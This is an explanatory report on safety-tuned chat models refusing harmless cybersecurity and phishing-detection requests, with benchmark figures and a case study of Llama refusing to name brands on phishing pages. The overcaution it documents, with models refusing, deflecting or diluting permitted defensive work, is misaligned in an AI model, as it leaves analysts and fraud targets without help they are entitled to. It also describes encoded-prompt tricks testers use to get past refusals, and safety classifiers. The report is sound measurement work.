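# Over-blocking in safety-tuned language models: refusals of harmless security and fraud-awareness requests

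## How chat models come to refuse, and what defenders ask of them

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude refuse some requests. Their developers train them to do this and add further checks because a model that writes good code and persuasive prose can also help a criminal produce malware (malicious software) or a fake email from a bank. The same measures stop some harmless requests. Over-blocking means refusing, filtering or weakening the answer to a request that the provider's own policy would allow, and a single instance is called a false refusal. People who protect computers or look out for fraud are exposed to over-blocking because they handle attackers' material all day. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many of them were facing high refusal rates across the leading models in August 2026.

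An analyst who finds a suspicious login page might paste a screenshot and the web address into a chat model and ask which company the page imitates. She asks because a page that looks like Facebook's but has an unrelated address is very probably fake. The model might reply that it cannot help.

In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, Ji and Kim (2025) gave six models the address, screenshot and underlying code of 19,131 real phishing pages from 2024 and asked whether each page was phishing. Meta's Llama refused 196 of them, about 1%, with "I cannot assist you with that" or a similar reply. It also refused pages when asked which brand they imitated. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash refused none of the 19,131.

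A refusal rate of one per cent is low, but these refusals came from the model itself. Ji and Kim ran Llama on their own graphics processors, so no provider's filter could have caused them. Refusals can also come from other sources.

### Where a refusal can arise

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and people reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The provider can therefore put other systems before and after the model. Anyone can download the parameters (the numbers set during training) of an open-weight model, such as Llama, and run the model on their own machines.

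Both kinds have usually gone through safety training, the stage in which a model learns which requests to refuse. A model trained this way refuses in ordinary prose, often giving a reason or offering something milder.

The system prompt can also cause a refusal. It is a block of instructions that a product's builder places ahead of the user's message, and most users never see it. A shop's customer-service assistant may be told to discuss only deliveries and returns, and will then refuse a question about a phishing email that the same model would answer elsewhere. Providers sometimes change the system prompt during a conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company automatically adds instructions when it detects that a user may be trying to generate spam or malware.

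A safety classifier is a separate automated system that reads requests or answers and can block them. Anthropic runs several at once, each made from a version of Claude to detect a particular kind of violation. OpenAI has also added classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers inside it as it computes (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Users may still get an answer when a classifier blocks a request. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, for example, it sent queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The provider chooses how readily a classifier blocks.

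An account's access level does not itself block requests, but it changes how strict the other layers are. Since August 2026 OpenAI has offered approved defenders a tier called Daybreak Blue, which Axios describes as the model GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails. That description does not cover the refusals trained into the model. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public and gave a small group of defenders Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. An account's status can also make a model stricter. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

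OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how refusals depend on the user's account and the model. The user asks for a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw, for a published vulnerability in React Server Components, software behind many websites. OpenAI treats this as a defensive task in which a team that has repaired the flaw wants to confirm that the attack now fails. On an ordinary GPT-5.5 account, the user may see a notice that the chat "was flagged for possible cybersecurity risk", or the model may decline to write the exploit and offer a version scanner or rules for searching logs instead. A vetted account in the company's Trusted Access programme gets the exploit, with documentation. If the user then asks to run it against a live address, the vetted account is refused, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant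 that OpenAI trained to be more permissive, goes ahead.

The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers of access. Anthropic warns approved members that they may still encounter model refusals and classifier blocks on work their tier allows.

Running an open-weight model locally removes most of these controls. The provider has no account to grade, no classifier screens the request unless the user installs one, and the user writes the system prompt. The safety training remains because it is part of the downloaded parameters, and Ji and Kim's 196 refusals are an example of its effect. Someone with the skill can train it out. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, a study of refusals at a student cyber-defence contest, that attackers can do this, while defenders who work under an organisation's rules will tend to rely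 on safety-tuned models.

However, a model with fewer layers of filtering does not necessarily refuse less. In Ji and Kim's test, only the model running on the researchers' own hardware blocked anything, even though the providers of the two hosted models could filter whatever they liked.

### From a written policy to a trained refusal

In its first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. After this stage, it will continue a request for malware about as readily as a request for a recipe. Refusals come from fine-tuning, which *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes as updating a trained model's parameters with a smaller set of examples suited to a purpose.

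Anthropic's usage policy sets out what people may and may not do with Claude. Its safeguards team considers how likely a misuse is and how widely it could cause physical, psychological, economic or societal harm, or harm to individual autonomy. The team also has outside specialists test the policy against difficult prompts. It then works out with the fine-tuning staff which behaviours to build into the model.

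To teach a model a policy written for people, developers first have to turn it into examples. In outline, they gather requests that the policy forbids, requests that it allows, and some near the line. For each, they obtain a preferred answer from a human writer or from another model following written principles. For example, they pair a request to build a password-stealing page with a refusal, and a question about how such pages fool people with a proper explanation. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model's parameters to make the preferred answer to each request more probable.

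Developers commonly follow this with a round of comparisons. A reviewer, human or automated, sees two answers to the same request and picks the one that fits the policy better. From many such picks the developer trains a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. In the standard form, if answers A and B score r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a reviewer prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

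Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises an answer's chance to about 88%. The chat model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chat model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. If refusing to help steal passwords scores well, that refusal becomes more likely, and so do refusals of similar requests. When Anthropic finds harmful outputs in its tests, it can revise the reward model for later training or change the system prompt of a model already in use.

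Training leaves the model with a tendency to refuse, spread across its parameters, rather than a set of rules it looks up. This tendency extends to requests no training example covered, as it must, because nobody could list every harmful request in advance. But it can also lead the model to refuse a harmless request because it looks like a harmful one.

The newest models are better at avoiding unnecessary refusals, at least in their makers' tests. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. But two days before the release, the company wrote that it expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately intends, and to sometimes slow or stop defensive security work. Both can be true, because the tests covered the model's answers to requests in general, while the warning covered the whole stack of protections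 around one unusually sensitive subject.

### What defenders ask for

Much professional defence is the work of security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network and sort real intrusions from false alarms. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security firm eSentire put to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts mostly asked what something meant, and made the decisions about alerts themselves. According to the breakdown in the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), about 31% of queries concerned understanding, analysing or writing commands, and 22% concerned drafting and editing text. Singh and colleagues excluded only 32 further queries because they lacked a meaningful answer, for reasons such as missing input, which suggests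 that GPT-4 seldom refused such everyday questions.

More recent systems also do part of the investigation. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, spent 14 months in a university's security centre and built an agent, a model that can use other software, to investigate alerts. It checks an outside address against threat databases, searches the logs for the internal machine that contacted it, traces that machine to its owner and drafts a report. Analysts used it by choice in the last four months, and in more than 90% of cases its output went into their closing reports. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time, though the estimate relies on the analysts' own account of how long the manual work took. The agent runs on a local model, so that names and internal addresses stay on the network, and analysts can rewrite its system prompt. If it refuses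 a request, the most likely cause is therefore the model's safety training.

Defensive work involves much more than alerts, and non-specialists do some of it. Anyone who checks a suspicious text message is doing the first task in this table.

| Task | What the defender does | Sample request |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing detection | Judges whether a message or page impersonates a trusted organisation to steal passwords or money | "Which company is this login page imitating, and is this its real address?" |
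| Malware analysis | Takes malicious software apart to learn what it does and how to spot it | "Explain what this script from an infected laptop does." |
| Vulnerability assessment | Looks for weaknesses and decides which to fix first | "Could someone get past this login code without a password?" |
| System hardening | Changes settings and removes unneeded software to make a break-in harder | "Which services should I switch off on this web server?" |
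| Log analysis | Reads the records computers keep of their activity, looking for signs of intrusion | "Which of these 200 sign-ins look wrong?" |
| Incident response | Contains an attack, removes the intruder and restores the systems | "An intruder has an administrator's password. What do I cut off first?" |
| Staff training | Teaches colleagues to recognise attacks, sometimes with mock ones | "Write a fake parcel-delivery email for our phishing exercise." |

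Defenders use attackers' terms. An exploit gets an intruder into a system, and the payload then carries out the attack's purpose, such as encrypting files for ransom. Command-and-control, or C2, is the channel an attacker uses to send instructions to machines they have taken over. A red team attacks an organisation with its permission to find weak points, and a blue team defends it. Campbell and colleagues analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in the United States, where student blue teams defend live systems against professional red teams.

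Campbell and colleagues give "how does this persistence mechanism work?" as a typical blue-team question. Persistence is malware's ability to survive a restart. A defender might ask where in Windows a program that comes back after every restart could be hooking itself in, while an attacker might ask where to hook one in. A good answer to either question would list largely the same startup folders, scheduled tasks and background services. The defender would use the list to find and delete the malware, and the attacker would use it to choose a hiding place. Sometimes the two requests are worded identically. "Find vulnerabilities in my code", an example from OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), could come from a programmer about to repair the code or from someone planning to break into a system that runs it.

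Providers try to sort these tasks by risk. For Fable 5's classifiers, Anthropic counts log analysis, incident response, malware analysis and security awareness training as benign. It puts finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find in a low-risk group, but still blocks a large fraction of that group. It classes penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break in) and exploit development as high-risk, and expects to block them until it can better limit access to known good actors. It prohibits building malware or command-and-control channels. In the help pages for its generally available models, Anthropic warns that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis, even though it counts this work as benign for Fable 5.

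## What counts as over-blocking, and how it is measured

Whether a refusal is false depends on the policy that applies. Claude Fable 5 follows Anthropic's policy when it declines to write a working exploit, but an OpenAI model that declines the same request from a vetted user testing a repair is making a mistake, even if the two refusals are identical word for word. Anyone who reports a false refusal therefore has to name the policy and, because providers now give users different levels of access, the account's access level.

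A block counts as over-blocking if it stops something the provider's usage policy lets people do with the model. Providers set classifiers to block some of this permitted work, as Anthropic does with a large fraction of low-risk vulnerability searches on Fable 5. These blocks are still over-blocking, even though the provider accepted them in advance to stop more attacks.

### Replies that fall short of an answer

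An analyst gives a model a script from an infected laptop and asks what it does. The model may refuse outright. It may deflect, ignoring the script and offering advice on keeping Windows up to date. Or it may help only vaguely, telling her that the script downloads a file and could be harmful. That answer leaves out the address the script contacts and the folder it hides in, both of which she needs to clean the other machines.

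If the policy allows malware analysis, all of these replies are over-blocking. Researchers can reasonably count deflections together with refusals, because both leave the analyst's question unanswered. Vague help is harder to score. The model's training may restrict its answer, or the model may be unable to interpret the script, and a tester can tell which only by measuring what the model can do without restrictions.

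Partial answers have mattered more since OpenAI changed its training in August 2025. *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes how OpenAI taught GPT-5 to give as much help as its safety limits allow, whereas earlier training had pushed models to either comply or refuse. Its example is a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, which could come from someone planning a 4 July party or building a bomb. OpenAI found that the new method made the model safer and more helpful, especially on dual-use requests. The method also makes refusal counts less informative, because they miss cases where a model gives a defender only half of what she asked for.

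With fallback, a weaker model answers the blocked request. If the product shows a notice of the switch, the analyst can judge the answer accordingly or take her question elsewhere. Without a notice, she or a researcher testing the stronger model may blame that model for a poor explanation. Neither kind of fallback raises the false refusal rate, but both are over-blocking when they make the answer worse.

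An "uncertain" verdict counts as an answer, not a refusal. If half the script is missing, "I can't tell from this fragment whether it is malicious" is a proper answer and possibly the best one. A tester should mark it right or wrong, like any other verdict. A model could also claim uncertainty to avoid answering, which a tester can check by including equally incomplete scripts on mundane subjects. If the model is unsure only about the alarming scripts, its uncertainty is more likely due to caution than to the missing code.

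### Hard cases

A student preparing for a cyber-defence competition wants a program that tries common passwords against her own team's accounts, to find the weak ones before the opposing team does. Someone applying Anthropic's categories for Fable 5 could call this penetration testing, which the company expects to block, or a search for weaknesses that existing tools already find, which it rates as low-risk. Free password-guessing tools have been around for decades, which favours the low-risk reading. But nobody can say whether a refusal would be false until the category is settled.

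Suppose an office manager asks for a fake parcel-delivery email to use in a phishing exercise. Anthropic counts security awareness training as benign for Fable 5, and if that includes writing the mock emails, refusing is over-blocking. But a criminal could send exactly the same request. Refusing him would do some good, but only by luck, because the model couldn't tell him from the manager. Testers therefore score a reply against the request as the model received it. They write the requests themselves and decide beforehand which ones are harmless.

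Whether refusing to provide an exploit for testing a repair counts as over-blocking depends on the user's account. If an OpenAI model offers only a version scanner instead, that is a false refusal for a vetted user, but it is within the limits of an ordinary user's account, even though both users need the same thing.

A provider that counts false refusals against its own policy can lower the rate by making the policy stricter, without helping anyone more. Outside researchers avoid this by deciding for themselves which requests are harmless and giving every model the same set. Their figures measure each model against the researchers' policy, which may be looser than the provider's.

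### Two rates, and what one of them hides

The false refusal rate is a simple fraction:

false refusal rate = harmless requests refused / harmless requests sent

A false refusal rate means little without the refusal rate on harmful requests, since a model that answers everything has a false refusal rate of zero. For example, suppose two hypothetical models are each given 100 requests for help with an attack and 100 borderline requests, which are harmless but look harmful. Model A refuses 95 of the attack requests and 40 of the borderline ones. Model B refuses 85 and 5, respectively.

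On the attack requests alone, A does better than B, 95% to 85%. With samples of 100, the margin of error on that difference is about 8 points either way, so the lead is probably real but might be small. A stops 10 more attacks than B but also refuses 35 more harmless borderline requests, or 3.5 for each extra attack stopped. If the two kinds of request arrived in equal numbers, A would be the better choice only for someone who thought helping one attacker was at least 3.5 times as bad as refusing one defender. The attack results alone don't show this tradeoff, and ranking models by them would put one that refused every request above both A and B.

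*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), from researchers at Meta, was the first security test to plot the two rates against each other. The researchers defined the false refusal rate for a given risk as the percentage of benign prompts that a model refuses because it mistakes them for unsafe ones. They already had a set of attack requests from December 2023, covering ten categories of attacker technique, and used a second model to judge whether each reply complied. Many of those requests could have come from either an attacker or a defender, such as a request to scan a network for open ports, which is sometimes legitimate. The researchers therefore added a set of borderline requests on a wide range of subjects, including cyber-defence. In March and April 2024 they ran both sets on models from the Llama 3 and CodeLlama families, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro.

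Several models refused fewer than 15% of the borderline requests, which were harmless, while still refusing most of the attack requests. CodeLlama-70B, a version of Llama specialised for programming, refused 70% of the borderline requests. It had looked like a success on the attack requests alone, because earlier CodeLlama models had complied with attackers more often than general-purpose models, and Bhatt and colleagues noted that the 70B version refused nearly as often as the best models.

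These figures describe models that are at least two generations out of date, and the comparison was uneven because GPT-4 may have had extra filters that the downloadable models lacked. The attack set also contained requests that a defender might well make. Models lost marks for answering a sample prompt that asks for a script to scan a network for services with remotely exploitable flaws, although such scans are routine work for anyone who maintains a network.

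Two general tests of over-blocking are widely used. XSTest has 450 prompts, pairing harmless ones that sound dangerous with similar ones that are unsafe. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page now lists it as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models. OR-Bench applies the same idea to a much larger set of prompts generated by a language model.

### The Safety Index of December 2026

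The broadest current comparison is the Safety Index, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026. As Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains, the company gives models harmful and harmless requests about the same types of harm, then combines the percentage of harmful requests they refuse with the percentage of harmless requests they answer. The index covers 56 models and uses five tests. Four are adapted from the public tests FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth to check whether models still refuse when a user tries common tricks for getting round refusals.

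The combined score gives more weight to refusing harmful requests, and the size of that weight can decide the order of the models. If the score is a plain weighted average and w is the weight on refusals, the invented models above would score

A: 95w + 60(1 − w)
B: 85w + 95(1 − w)

When w is two thirds, B scores 88 and A scores 83. A scores higher than B once w exceeds 7/9, or about 78%. A defender choosing a model would do better to look at the two percentages separately.

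Security is a small part of the index. The first version covers risks such as offensive cyber, self-harm, child safety, and chemical and nuclear weapons. CyberSecEval is the only public component entirely about computer security. *FORTRESS* (2025) has 500 adversarial prompts, each with a benign version, on weapons and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activities. The last category is relevant to fraud, but FORTRESS has no cybersecurity section.

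Artificial Analysis also restricted the first version to harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This makes it easier to agree on which requests are harmful, but it leaves out most of the dual-use work that defenders complain models refuse, such as writing an exploit to check a repair. A high overall score is therefore weak evidence that a model will help with such work.

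Artificial Analysis reports refusals written by the model separately from blocks imposed by the provider's API, the interface through which programs use a hosted model. A provider can quickly relax an API block for a trusted account, whereas changing a trained refusal takes more training. Artificial Analysis tests hosted models through their makers' own services, with whatever filters those include, and runs open-weight models locally with no safety classifier. These are the conditions a determined attacker would face. In the ranking, a hosted model's score therefore reflects both its training and its filters, while an open-weight model's score reflects only its training.

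### How tests miscount

To calculate a refusal rate, researchers must first decide which replies are refusals. Many search for stock phrases because they have thousands of replies to sort. In a July 2026 test of security agents, *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) counted a reply as a refusal if it contained text, used no tool, and matched a list of phrases expressing apology, inability or policy. It also counted any reply the provider had marked as filtered.

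They describe the phrase search as a heuristic, and it can misclassify responses in both directions. It can count useful answers as refusals. "I'm sorry your account was hacked; change the password first" contains an apology but gives good advice, and "I'm unable to find any sign of phishing" is a verdict. The search can also count a deflection as an answer if the response changes the subject without using any of the phrases it looks for.

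The usual alternative is to have another language model judge the replies. Scale Labs, which publishes a leaderboard based on FORTRESS, calls keyword checks brittle and uses a panel of such judges, with a separate list of yes-or-no questions for each prompt. Judges also make mistakes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* that a judge built to spot successful attacks reported successful attacks in 61–70% of replies to ordinary harmless prompts.

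Few test-builders have checked how closely their judges agree. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed thirteen public sets of malicious-code requests and found that none reported Fleiss' kappa for its refusal labels. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several judges, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sets range from 100 to 12,662 prompts and contain different kinds of requests, so a 90% refusal rate on one cannot be compared with 80% on another.

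Some sets mix requests for malicious code with requests for an explanation, such as how a keylogger (a program that records what someone types) works. Defenders often need such explanations. The mixture matters because a model may refuse the two kinds of request at different rates. In their own unpublished benchmark, Young and Moody found that thirteen coding models refused nearly all the explanation requests, and that the gap between a model's refusal rates on the two kinds ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points.

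A more basic fault is to leave out harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues found this fault in research on encoded prompts, where the usual test sends only harmful requests and reports how many the model refused. Testers disguise these requests to see whether a safety-trained model still refuses them. One disguise replaces letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin one, which phishers also do in web addresses.

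Zhang and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes to four small open-weight models, first in plain text and then in disguised form. They subtracted the refusal rate for harmless requests from the rate for harmful ones and called the result the harm gap. The hypothetical model A has a harm gap of 0.55, and model B has a harm gap of 0.80.

Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones when they were written in plain text, a gap of 82 percentage points. When the requests were disguised, it refused 99% of both, so the gap was zero. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the disguised harmful requests and 30% of the disguised harmless ones, a gap of 61 points. Llama refused disguised requests at the same rate whether or not they were harmful, but a test using only the harmful ones would make it look slightly safer than Qwen.

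The disguised letters caused only part of the loss. Testers normally wrap such a request in a template to tell the model that the text is encoded and ask it to work with that text. When the researchers put ordinary text into the template, they found that the template accounted for the loss on two of the four models. The type of disguise also mattered, since Llama kept a gap of 0.18 with letters from a mathematical bold alphabet.

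Zhang and colleagues also followed one model through successive stages of safety training. Its refusals of disguised harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, a change too small to be sure of, while its harm gap on disguised text rose from 0.20 to 0.46. The standard test would have shown no progress, or a slight decline, even though the model had become much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. All of these models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading hosted ones, and the researchers make no claim about larger models. Harmless requests could be added just as easily to tests of larger models.

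Tests of ability have a different problem, which is how to score refusals. Suppose a model refuses to judge 10 of 100 phishing pages and judges 81 of the other 90 correctly. Its accuracy is 81% if refusals count as failures and 90% if the tester drops them. The lower figure measures how much help a user can expect, while the higher one measures the model's skill. If the tester publishes one figure without the number of refusals, readers have to guess which one it is.

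Kassianik and colleagues published the refusals, and the results show how much refusals can matter. They gave models 39 attack exercises from Cybench, in which an agent has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They ran each exercise three times, for 117 attempts. They also set 31 questions that an agent answers by searching the victim's logs from two staged incidents, a defaced website and a ransomware infection, and ran each question three times, for 93 attempts.

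| Model | Attack attempts refused (of 117) | Attack attempts solved | Defence attempts with a refusal (of 93) | Defence points earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 94.1% | 0 | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0 | 86.4% | 0 | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 79.5% | 0 | 83.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 76.2% | 2 | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 65.8% | 0 | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 9.4% | 0 | 91.4% |
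| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 0% | 5 | 88.4% |

Refusals counted as failures on the attack exercises. Fable 5 scored zero because it refused every attempt before using a single tool, so its score is not evidence about its skill. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% because it solved all 11 attempts it did not refuse. Without the refusal column, a reader would conclude that Fable 5 was the least capable model in the table and Sol the second least.

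The researchers ran Sol again after their account had passed the first level of OpenAI's identity verification, around 20 July 2026, and it solved 87.2%. Verification is the obvious explanation, but the two runs were also on different dates, and the provider's systems may have changed between them. Sol's score on the defence questions fell from 91.4% to 78.8% between the same two runs, which verification doesn't obviously explain.

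The two refusal columns follow different rules. On the attack exercises the researchers counted only refusals that ended in failure, but on the defence questions they counted any refusal, even if the agent went on to earn points. Neither column separates false refusals from justified ones. Fable 5's 117 refusals of attack exercises fit Anthropic's policy of blocking penetration testing and exploit development on that model. Its 5 refusals on the defence questions, about 5% of attempts, came during log analysis and incident response, which Anthropic counts as benign, so they were false refusals unless the phrase search misclassified them.

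## Recognising phishing pages, logos and brands

A defender can expose a fake login page by naming the company it imitates, a step called brand identification, and then checking whether that company owns the page's address. If a model refuses to name the company, the defender can't complete the first step.

### From a logo to a verdict

Bhargude, Gonehal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Linguistic Prompting (ALP) Enhances Phishing Webpage Detection*, wrote out a fake Apple page as an example for models to learn from. The page has a sharp Apple logo and a sign-in button in Apple's colours, and its address strings together the words "secure", "appleid" and "login". A detector can deal with it in three steps:

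1. Name the brand that the page shows, which is Apple.
2. Look up the domains (the registered names in web addresses) that Apple really uses.
3. Compare them with the page's own domain. Apple doesn't use this one, so the page is phishing.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *KnowPhish*, state the rule formally. If b is the brand that the detector names on a page, then the page is

phishing, if there is a b and the page's domain is not one of b's domains
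benign, otherwise

The rule keeps working when phishers change their designs because they almost never gain control of the real company's domain. But it misses pages that don't imitate any company. *MemoPhishAgent* (Chen, Kafai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a page that simply offers free gift cards.

Older detectors identified the brand by matching logos against a hand-compiled list. The well-known Phishpedia and PhishIntention started with 277 brands. Phishers switch to new brands faster than such lists grow. Of 391 brands in a collection of phishing pages from late 2022, only 118 had appeared in a collection about three years older. Li, Huang and colleagues therefore built a list of about 20,000 brands automatically, and used a language model to identify the brand from the page's text and address when logo matching failed. *PhishAgent* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) added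 web searches for the brand's name and the page's domain, to cover companies missing from the list. Another 2024 system, described in *Small Language Models for Phishing Website Detection* (2025), uses two models. The first identifies the brand from the page's code and a screenshot, and the second uses that name and the domain to decide whether the page is phishing.

When a model refuses, it names no brand for the detector to compare with the page's domain, so the detector follows the second line of the rule and records the page as benign. A wrong answer would usually do less damage. In one of Ji and Kim's examples, GPT-4.1 mistook a Facebook logo for Microsoft's. A detector following the rule would still have flagged a phishing page, because the phisher's domain wouldn't belong to Microsoft either.

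A phishing detector's developer can handle refusals by treating them as warnings, or by passing the page to a second model or a person. Otherwise, a phisher could evade the detector by adding content that makes the model refuse. Someone who pastes a screenshot into a chat window at least knows that the model hasn't answered, but she has to find the company's real address herself.

### Asking whether a page is phishing

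Ji and Kim started with 445,011 addresses from the Anti-Phishing Working Group's database of reported phishing sites, from January to September 2024. About two thirds of the pages still loaded. They focused on the 200 most imitated brands, grouped pages that looked alike, kept at most three from each group and checked the labels by hand. This left 19,131 pages, which turned out to imitate 253 brands. They added 243 genuine pages, one for each brand that was still active. Because they removed near-duplicates, their percentages describe the variety of phishing designs rather than the pages a typical victim sees.

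Ji and Kim tested seven models. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash are hosted, and the other five are open-weight models with 1 to 11 billion parameters. One of the five, R1, reads only text and was tested only on the brand task described below. For comparison, they also ran Phishpedia and PhishIntention, after adding 190 brands to those systems' lists.

| Detector | Called phishing | Called benign | Uncertain | Refused |
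|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.9% | 0.9% | 5.2% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.5% | 2.8% | 6.7% | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 70.1% | 28.7% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.2% | 5.2% | 29.6% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-tiny | 47.2% | 52.5% | 0.3% | 0 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 13–14% | 13–14% | 73.1% | 0 |
| Phishpedia, longer list | 43.2% | 56.6% | 0.2% | 0 |
| PhishIntention, longer list | 31.8% | 68.0% | 0.2% | 0 |

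Every row covers the same 19,131 phishing pages, so "called phishing" is always the correct answer. Llama called 5,490 of them benign, 28 times as many as the 196 it refused. Janus and Qwen refused none but were often uncertain.

On the genuine pages, GPT-4.1 raised 7 false alarms, Gemini 15 and Llama 16. Llama refused none of these pages, but that doesn't show that phishing pages are more likely than genuine ones to make it refuse, because at a refusal rate of 1% one would expect only two or three refusals among 243 pages.

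Ji and Kim examined the screenshots of the 196 refused pages. They found that 176 (90%) imitated social media platforms, 47 had sexually explicit content, and 68 showed only a large logo or part of one. The groups overlap, since they add up to 291. Phishers often imitate social media platforms, so we can't tell whether Llama refused these pages at an unusually high rate without knowing their share of all 19,131 pages.

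### Asking for the brand alone

In a second task, Ji and Kim asked the models only which brand a page showed. The instructions asked for the most likely brand with some evidence, or "Unknown" if uncertain. In different tests, they gave the models a screenshot, logos cropped from it, the address, the page's code (HTML), or some combination. They also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The accuracies below are for temperature 0.

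| What the model saw | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 94.0% | 89.3% |
| Screenshot and address | 93.8% | 63.5% |
| Screenshot, address and code | 91.8% | 74.2% |
| Logo | 82.7% | 79.3% |
| Logo and address | 86.6% | 74.1% |
| Code | 68.1% | 60.3% |
| Address | 28.8% | 25.9% |

An address alone is little help in identifying the brand. One fake Facebook page, for example, was hosted on GitHub at an address that didn't include the word "Facebook". Adding the address to a screenshot barely changed GPT-4.1's score but lowered Llama's by 26 percentage points.

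Many of the lost answers were refusals. Ji and Kim found that refusals made up 49.71% of Llama's failures when it saw a screenshot and an address, and 35.26% when it saw a logo and an address. They don't give the number of refused pages, but their other figures imply it. Llama failed on 6,990 pages with a screenshot and an address, so

refusals: 6,990 × 0.4971 ≈ 3,475
share of all pages: 3,475 / 19,131 ≈ 18%
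accuracy on the pages it answered: (19,131 − 6,990) / (19,131 − 3,475) ≈ 77.5%

This is calculated from Ji and Kim's figures; they do not report it themselves. It assumes that the 49.71% describes the run at temperature 0, which produced the 6,990 failures. They ran Llama at five temperatures, and if the 49.71% comes from one of the other four, the refusals amount to between 18% and 22% of pages.

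Refusals therefore account for a little over half of the drop from 89.3% to 63.5%, if the refused pages were about as easy as the others. The rest of the drop comes from wrong answers and "Unknown". The same calculation for logos gives about 1,747 refusals, or 9% of pages, and an accuracy of 81.5% on the pages Llama answered, compared with 79.3% when it saw the logo alone. The address seems to have helped Llama when it answered, as it helped the other five models that could read logos, but the refusals outweighed the gain.

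Ji and Kim class a reply as "valid" if it contains at least one word from a list of terms to do with web pages. The list includes "help" and "request", which appear in many polite refusals, so a refusal can count as valid. Refusals could therefore make up half of Llama's failures when it was given a screenshot and an address, even though Ji and Kim class 86% of those failed replies as valid.

The study gives no comparable share of refusals for the hosted models, but their accuracy sets an upper limit. With a screenshot and an address, GPT-4.1 named the right brand on 93.8% of pages and Gemini on 94.6%, so neither can have refused on more than about 6%. Ji and Kim suspect that two of the other small models, DeepSeek-VL2-tiny and R1, sometimes refused when given only an address, but they did not separate refusals from empty replies. They documented refusals to recognise phishing pages in only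 one model, a small open-weight one from 2024, which is not evidence that commercial models in general refuse.

### Why Llama might have refused

Ji and Kim did not test any explanation for the refusals, but their figures are evidence against some obvious explanations. Llama refused 196 pages in the detection task. Sexual content could explain why it refused the 47 explicit pages, but not the 68 that showed only a logo. At least 81 more were neither explicit nor logo-only.

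Llama may have mistaken the task for a request to identify a person. Developers often train vision models not to name people in photographs, and *MOSSBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) mentions reports that Google's Gemini Advanced filtered out pictures of people altogether. Social media pages tend to contain many faces, which would fit the 176 refusals. But a page that shows only a logo has no face to identify.

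Llama correctly named 79.3% of logos shown alone, about the same as Qwen's 80.1%, and did better still on whole screenshots, which usually contain the logo. Caution about trademarks would explain the logo pages, but it is probably not the main cause. If it were, Llama should have done worst on logos alone.

A suspicious address is the explanation that best fits the brand results, because both refusal shares that Ji and Kim report come from requests that included one. The image mattered too, since a screenshot with an address led to about twice as many refusals as a logo with an address. Yet in the detection task, Llama refused only 1% of requests with the same screenshots and addresses. Those requests also included the page's code and asked whether the page was phishing, which made their purpose plain. Either difference could explain the lower refusal rate. The code may have helped in the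 brand task too, where adding it raised Llama's accuracy from 63.5% to 74.2%.

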